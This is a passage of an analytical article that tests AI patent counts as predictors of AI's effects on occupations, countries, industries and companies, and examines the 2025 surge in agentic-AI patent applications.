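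The best evidence for the approach comes from older technologies. Septiandri and colleagues applied it to patents on robots and software, and compared the resulting exposure scores with US census data from 1980 to 2010. Exposure to robots was associated with a 9% fall in employment and a 4% fall in wages, and exposure to software with a 10% fall in employment and a 7% fall in wages. Researchers can therefore use patent text to identify jobs that technology affects. But this analysis was retrospective and covered the whole period, so it doesn't show that anyone could have ranked the jobs correctly in 1980.

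### Did people use AI in those jobs?

Data on chatbot use offer a rough test. In 2025 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot and matched them to the activities that make up each occupation. They published the 40 occupations where AI was most applicable and the 40 where it was least. Several of these also appear among the 20 most affected or 20 least affected occupations in the patent ranking:

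| Occupation | Patent ranking | Copilot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers of computer-controlled machine tools | Most affected | Most applicable |
| Emergency call handlers | Most affected | Most applicable |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | Most affected | Least applicable |
| Proofreaders | Least affected | Most applicable |
| Brokerage clerks | Least affected | Most applicable |
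| Pile driver operators | Least affected | Least applicable |
| Dredge operators | Least affected | Least applicable |
| Floor sanders and finishers | Least affected | Least applicable |

Patent counts correctly predicted little AI use in heavy manual work, but hardly anyone expected AI to take over that work soon. The counts were much less accurate for office work. The patent method grouped proofreaders with butchers and quarry workers, even though proofreading is an obvious use for a language model.

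This test is slightly biased against the patent counts because many of the patents describe AI built into machines, such as forklifts and scanners, and chatbot conversations don't capture that use. Microsoft's records also include only what users asked about, not their occupations.

Employment and productivity data support the same conclusion, except that the patents did successfully suggest that AI would affect programming. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from its 2024 level. Septiandri and colleagues expected AI to assist software engineers more than replace them, and thought a shortage of workers in the sector would limit the harm. They may still be right about experienced developers. The fall among young ones could have other causes, such as companies hiring less after a boom.

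Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised marketing output by 50%, software developers' productivity by 26% and customer support staff's productivity by 14% or 15%. Of these three fields, only software stands out in the patent results.

The mismatch probably comes from the kind of AI in the patents. Septiandri and colleagues list each year's most common words in the patents that matched the most affected jobs. In 2016 the words were "patient", "image" and "planning", and in 2022 they were "control", "image" and "neural network". None of the words from 2016 to 2022 refers to text or conversation. The patents described AI that reads scans, steers vehicles and controls machines. Some companies and hospitals use such systems, but the AI that spread fastest after 2022 writes and answers questions. Septiandri and colleagues published their ranking almost two years after ChatGPT's release, but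 the patents they used all date from 2022 or earlier.

Webb's ranking did better in one respect, because it suggested that exposure to AI is concentrated in white-collar jobs, which fits how people have used AI since. Schmidt and Seegmiller cite it as evidence of this concentration, alongside a later study of language models. They also call the effect of AI on the demand for labour "elusive", despite more than a decade of investment by companies.

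Even a correct list of exposed jobs would not show whether those jobs will grow or shrink. Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025) used measures of exposure that go back almost two centuries and found that technology in the 20th century consistently raised demand for jobs that needed more education. That pattern may not hold if AI mainly affects educated workers, and a forecast based on how earlier technologies affected exposed jobs could then get even the direction of the change wrong.

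### Countries and industries

Countries with many AI patents do not reliably have high rates of AI use. South Korea has the most AI patents per head, according to Stanford HAI. Dividing Stanford's totals for 2024 by population gives about 7 grants per 100,000 people in China and just under 5 in the United States. Stanford HAI lists Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries where generative AI use is higher than their incomes would suggest, at 61% and 54% of the population. The United States ranks 24th in generative AI use, at 28.3%.

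Income is a better guide to AI adoption than patents are, since Stanford HAI finds that adoption correlates strongly with GDP per head. This makes sense for software that anyone can use over the internet, because a user in Dubai doesn't need a local inventor. Singapore is a less certain example of this, because its patent data has gaps and may be missing some AI patents.

The adoption figures are hard to compare too. Stanford HAI also says that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years. If that were a world average, it would be hard to see how a country at 28.3% could rank as high as 24th. The two figures almost certainly come from different measures, which may define a user differently. A forecaster testing patent counts against adoption has to choose between adoption measures that may differ as much as the patent counts do.

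Patents and deployment match better for industrial robots. China's share of the world's AI patent grants rose from 69.7% to 74.2% between 2023 and 2024, and its share of new industrial robots rose from 51.1% to 54%. Many of these robots use little AI, and the comparison covers only one year. Still, a link is more plausible here, because a country that makes machines often installs many of them in its own factories. Stanford HAI found that organisations' overall use of AI grew fastest in China and Europe in 2025. This fits the patent counts for China but not for Europe, because all countries other than China and the United States together received only about 14% of AI grants in 2024.

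The results by industry are also mixed. Septiandri and colleagues' patent scores are highest for healthcare, information technology and manufacturing, and lowest for sectors that include construction, hotels and restaurants, education and finance. The US Census Bureau's regular surveys of businesses have found the highest AI use in the information sector and very low use in construction and in hotels and restaurants, which roughly matches the patent scores. But by 2025, use was above average in education and finance and below average in manufacturing, the opposite of what a forecaster would have expected from the scores.

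The Census survey counts a business as an AI user however it uses AI. A bank that summarises documents with a chatbot counts the same as a factory that has rebuilt its production line around machine vision. If industries were ranked by how much AI had changed production, manufacturing might place higher.

### Companies that file AI patents

Early patents are a good sign of which companies will hire for a technology. Kalyani and colleagues identified the companies that together held half of the early patents on each technology. In the technology's emergence year, these companies' share of the job adverts for it was about 21 times what it would have been if the adverts were spread evenly by company size. This advantage then shrank by 2.3% a year. It exists partly because companies that invent a technology need people to develop it, so early patents indicate who will supply the technology more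 than who will use it.

Other researchers have linked AI patents to company growth. Dean Alderucci and colleagues found in 2020 that US companies with AI inventions had 25% faster employment growth and 40% faster revenue growth than similar companies without them. Giacomo Damioli and colleagues studied 5,257 companies worldwide that had applied for AI patents between 2000 and 2016. They reported in 2021 that filing more AI patent applications was associated with higher output per worker, mainly in smaller companies and in services.

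These companies may have filed more AI patents because they were growing. A company whose sales are rising can afford more engineers and patent lawyers, and it has more to protect. Good management could also produce both growth and patents. The link between the two is therefore not enough to show that AI made these companies grow, or that a rise in AI patents signals future growth.

Suppose two similar retailers have the same revenue. One launches a popular product, grows by 40%, and then spends some of the profit on an AI system for managing stock, which it patents. The other grows by 10% and patents nothing. Comparing the two would link the AI patent to 30 percentage points of extra growth, even if the stock system contributed nothing.

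Checking whether the patents came before the growth helps only partly, because managers who expect to grow may file in advance. A better test would use an outside event that changed some companies' patents but not their prospects. The Alice ruling on software patents is a candidate, but it changed how well companies could protect their inventions, so a test based on it would mostly measure the value of protection. This uncertainty matters to anyone using the results to forecast AI's effect on the economy, though not much to an investor who only wants to know which companies tend to grow.

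### The surge in patents on AI agents

AI agents are a recent case where patents may have come before deployment. IFI CLAIMS found that US applications on agentic AI rose by 40% in 2025. It also gives the growth over two years, 62% in the United States and 137% worldwide, which makes it possible to work out the growth for 2024:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US applications | Up 16% | Up 40% |
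| Worldwide applications | Up 49% | Up 59% |

Most of the US surge came in a single year. A forecaster looking at the US figures a year earlier would have seen 16% growth, which is not unusual for a popular technology. The worldwide figures were a clearer sign.

US AI patent grants did not surge. They rose by 14% in 2025 and by 70% since 2021, which is also about 14% a year. Grants may speed up later, but anyone who followed only granted patents would have seen no change in the growth rate.

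IFI CLAIMS announced the 2025 figures on 28 July 2026, more than half a year after 2025 ended. If it counts applications by publication date, inventors filed most of them 18 months earlier, between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Anyone who read the new applications each week could have spotted the trend during 2025 if they already knew which terms to search for.

By July 2026, companies had been selling AI agents for some time. Stanford HAI's timeline for March 2025 includes the software company ServiceNow's plan to buy Moveworks to expand its agentic AI products. In November 2025, investors valued Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, at $29.3 billion. A forecaster interested in software development could already easily see from the market everything the July 2026 total showed.

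For most other kinds of work, patent applications were rising before agents had spread through ordinary companies. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organisations surveyed in 2025 used AI in some form, but the share using agents was still in single digits in almost every business function. The rise in applications is the best example in recent AI data of patents coming before wide deployment, although product launches were an earlier signal and took less work to track.

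The patents are also limited evidence of who will use agents, because the leading applicants sell AI to other businesses. Nvidia had 128 US applications on agentic AI in 2025, Microsoft 112 and Google 91. Their filings show that suppliers expected demand. Applications from hospitals, insurers or shipping companies would be better evidence that those industries were preparing to use agents.

IFI CLAIMS probably overstates the surge in agentic AI when it reports that agentic AI now makes up 15% of AI patents, up from 7% in its previous findings. Growth in agentic applications can't explain that increase. If they rose by 40% while their share more than doubled, total US AI applications must have fallen by about a third, and IFI CLAIMS reports no such fall. Even the 62% rise over two years would require a fall of about a quarter. The two shares most likely come from different search terms or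 different sets of documents, so part of the apparent move towards agents may be a change in what IFI CLAIMS counts as agentic AI.
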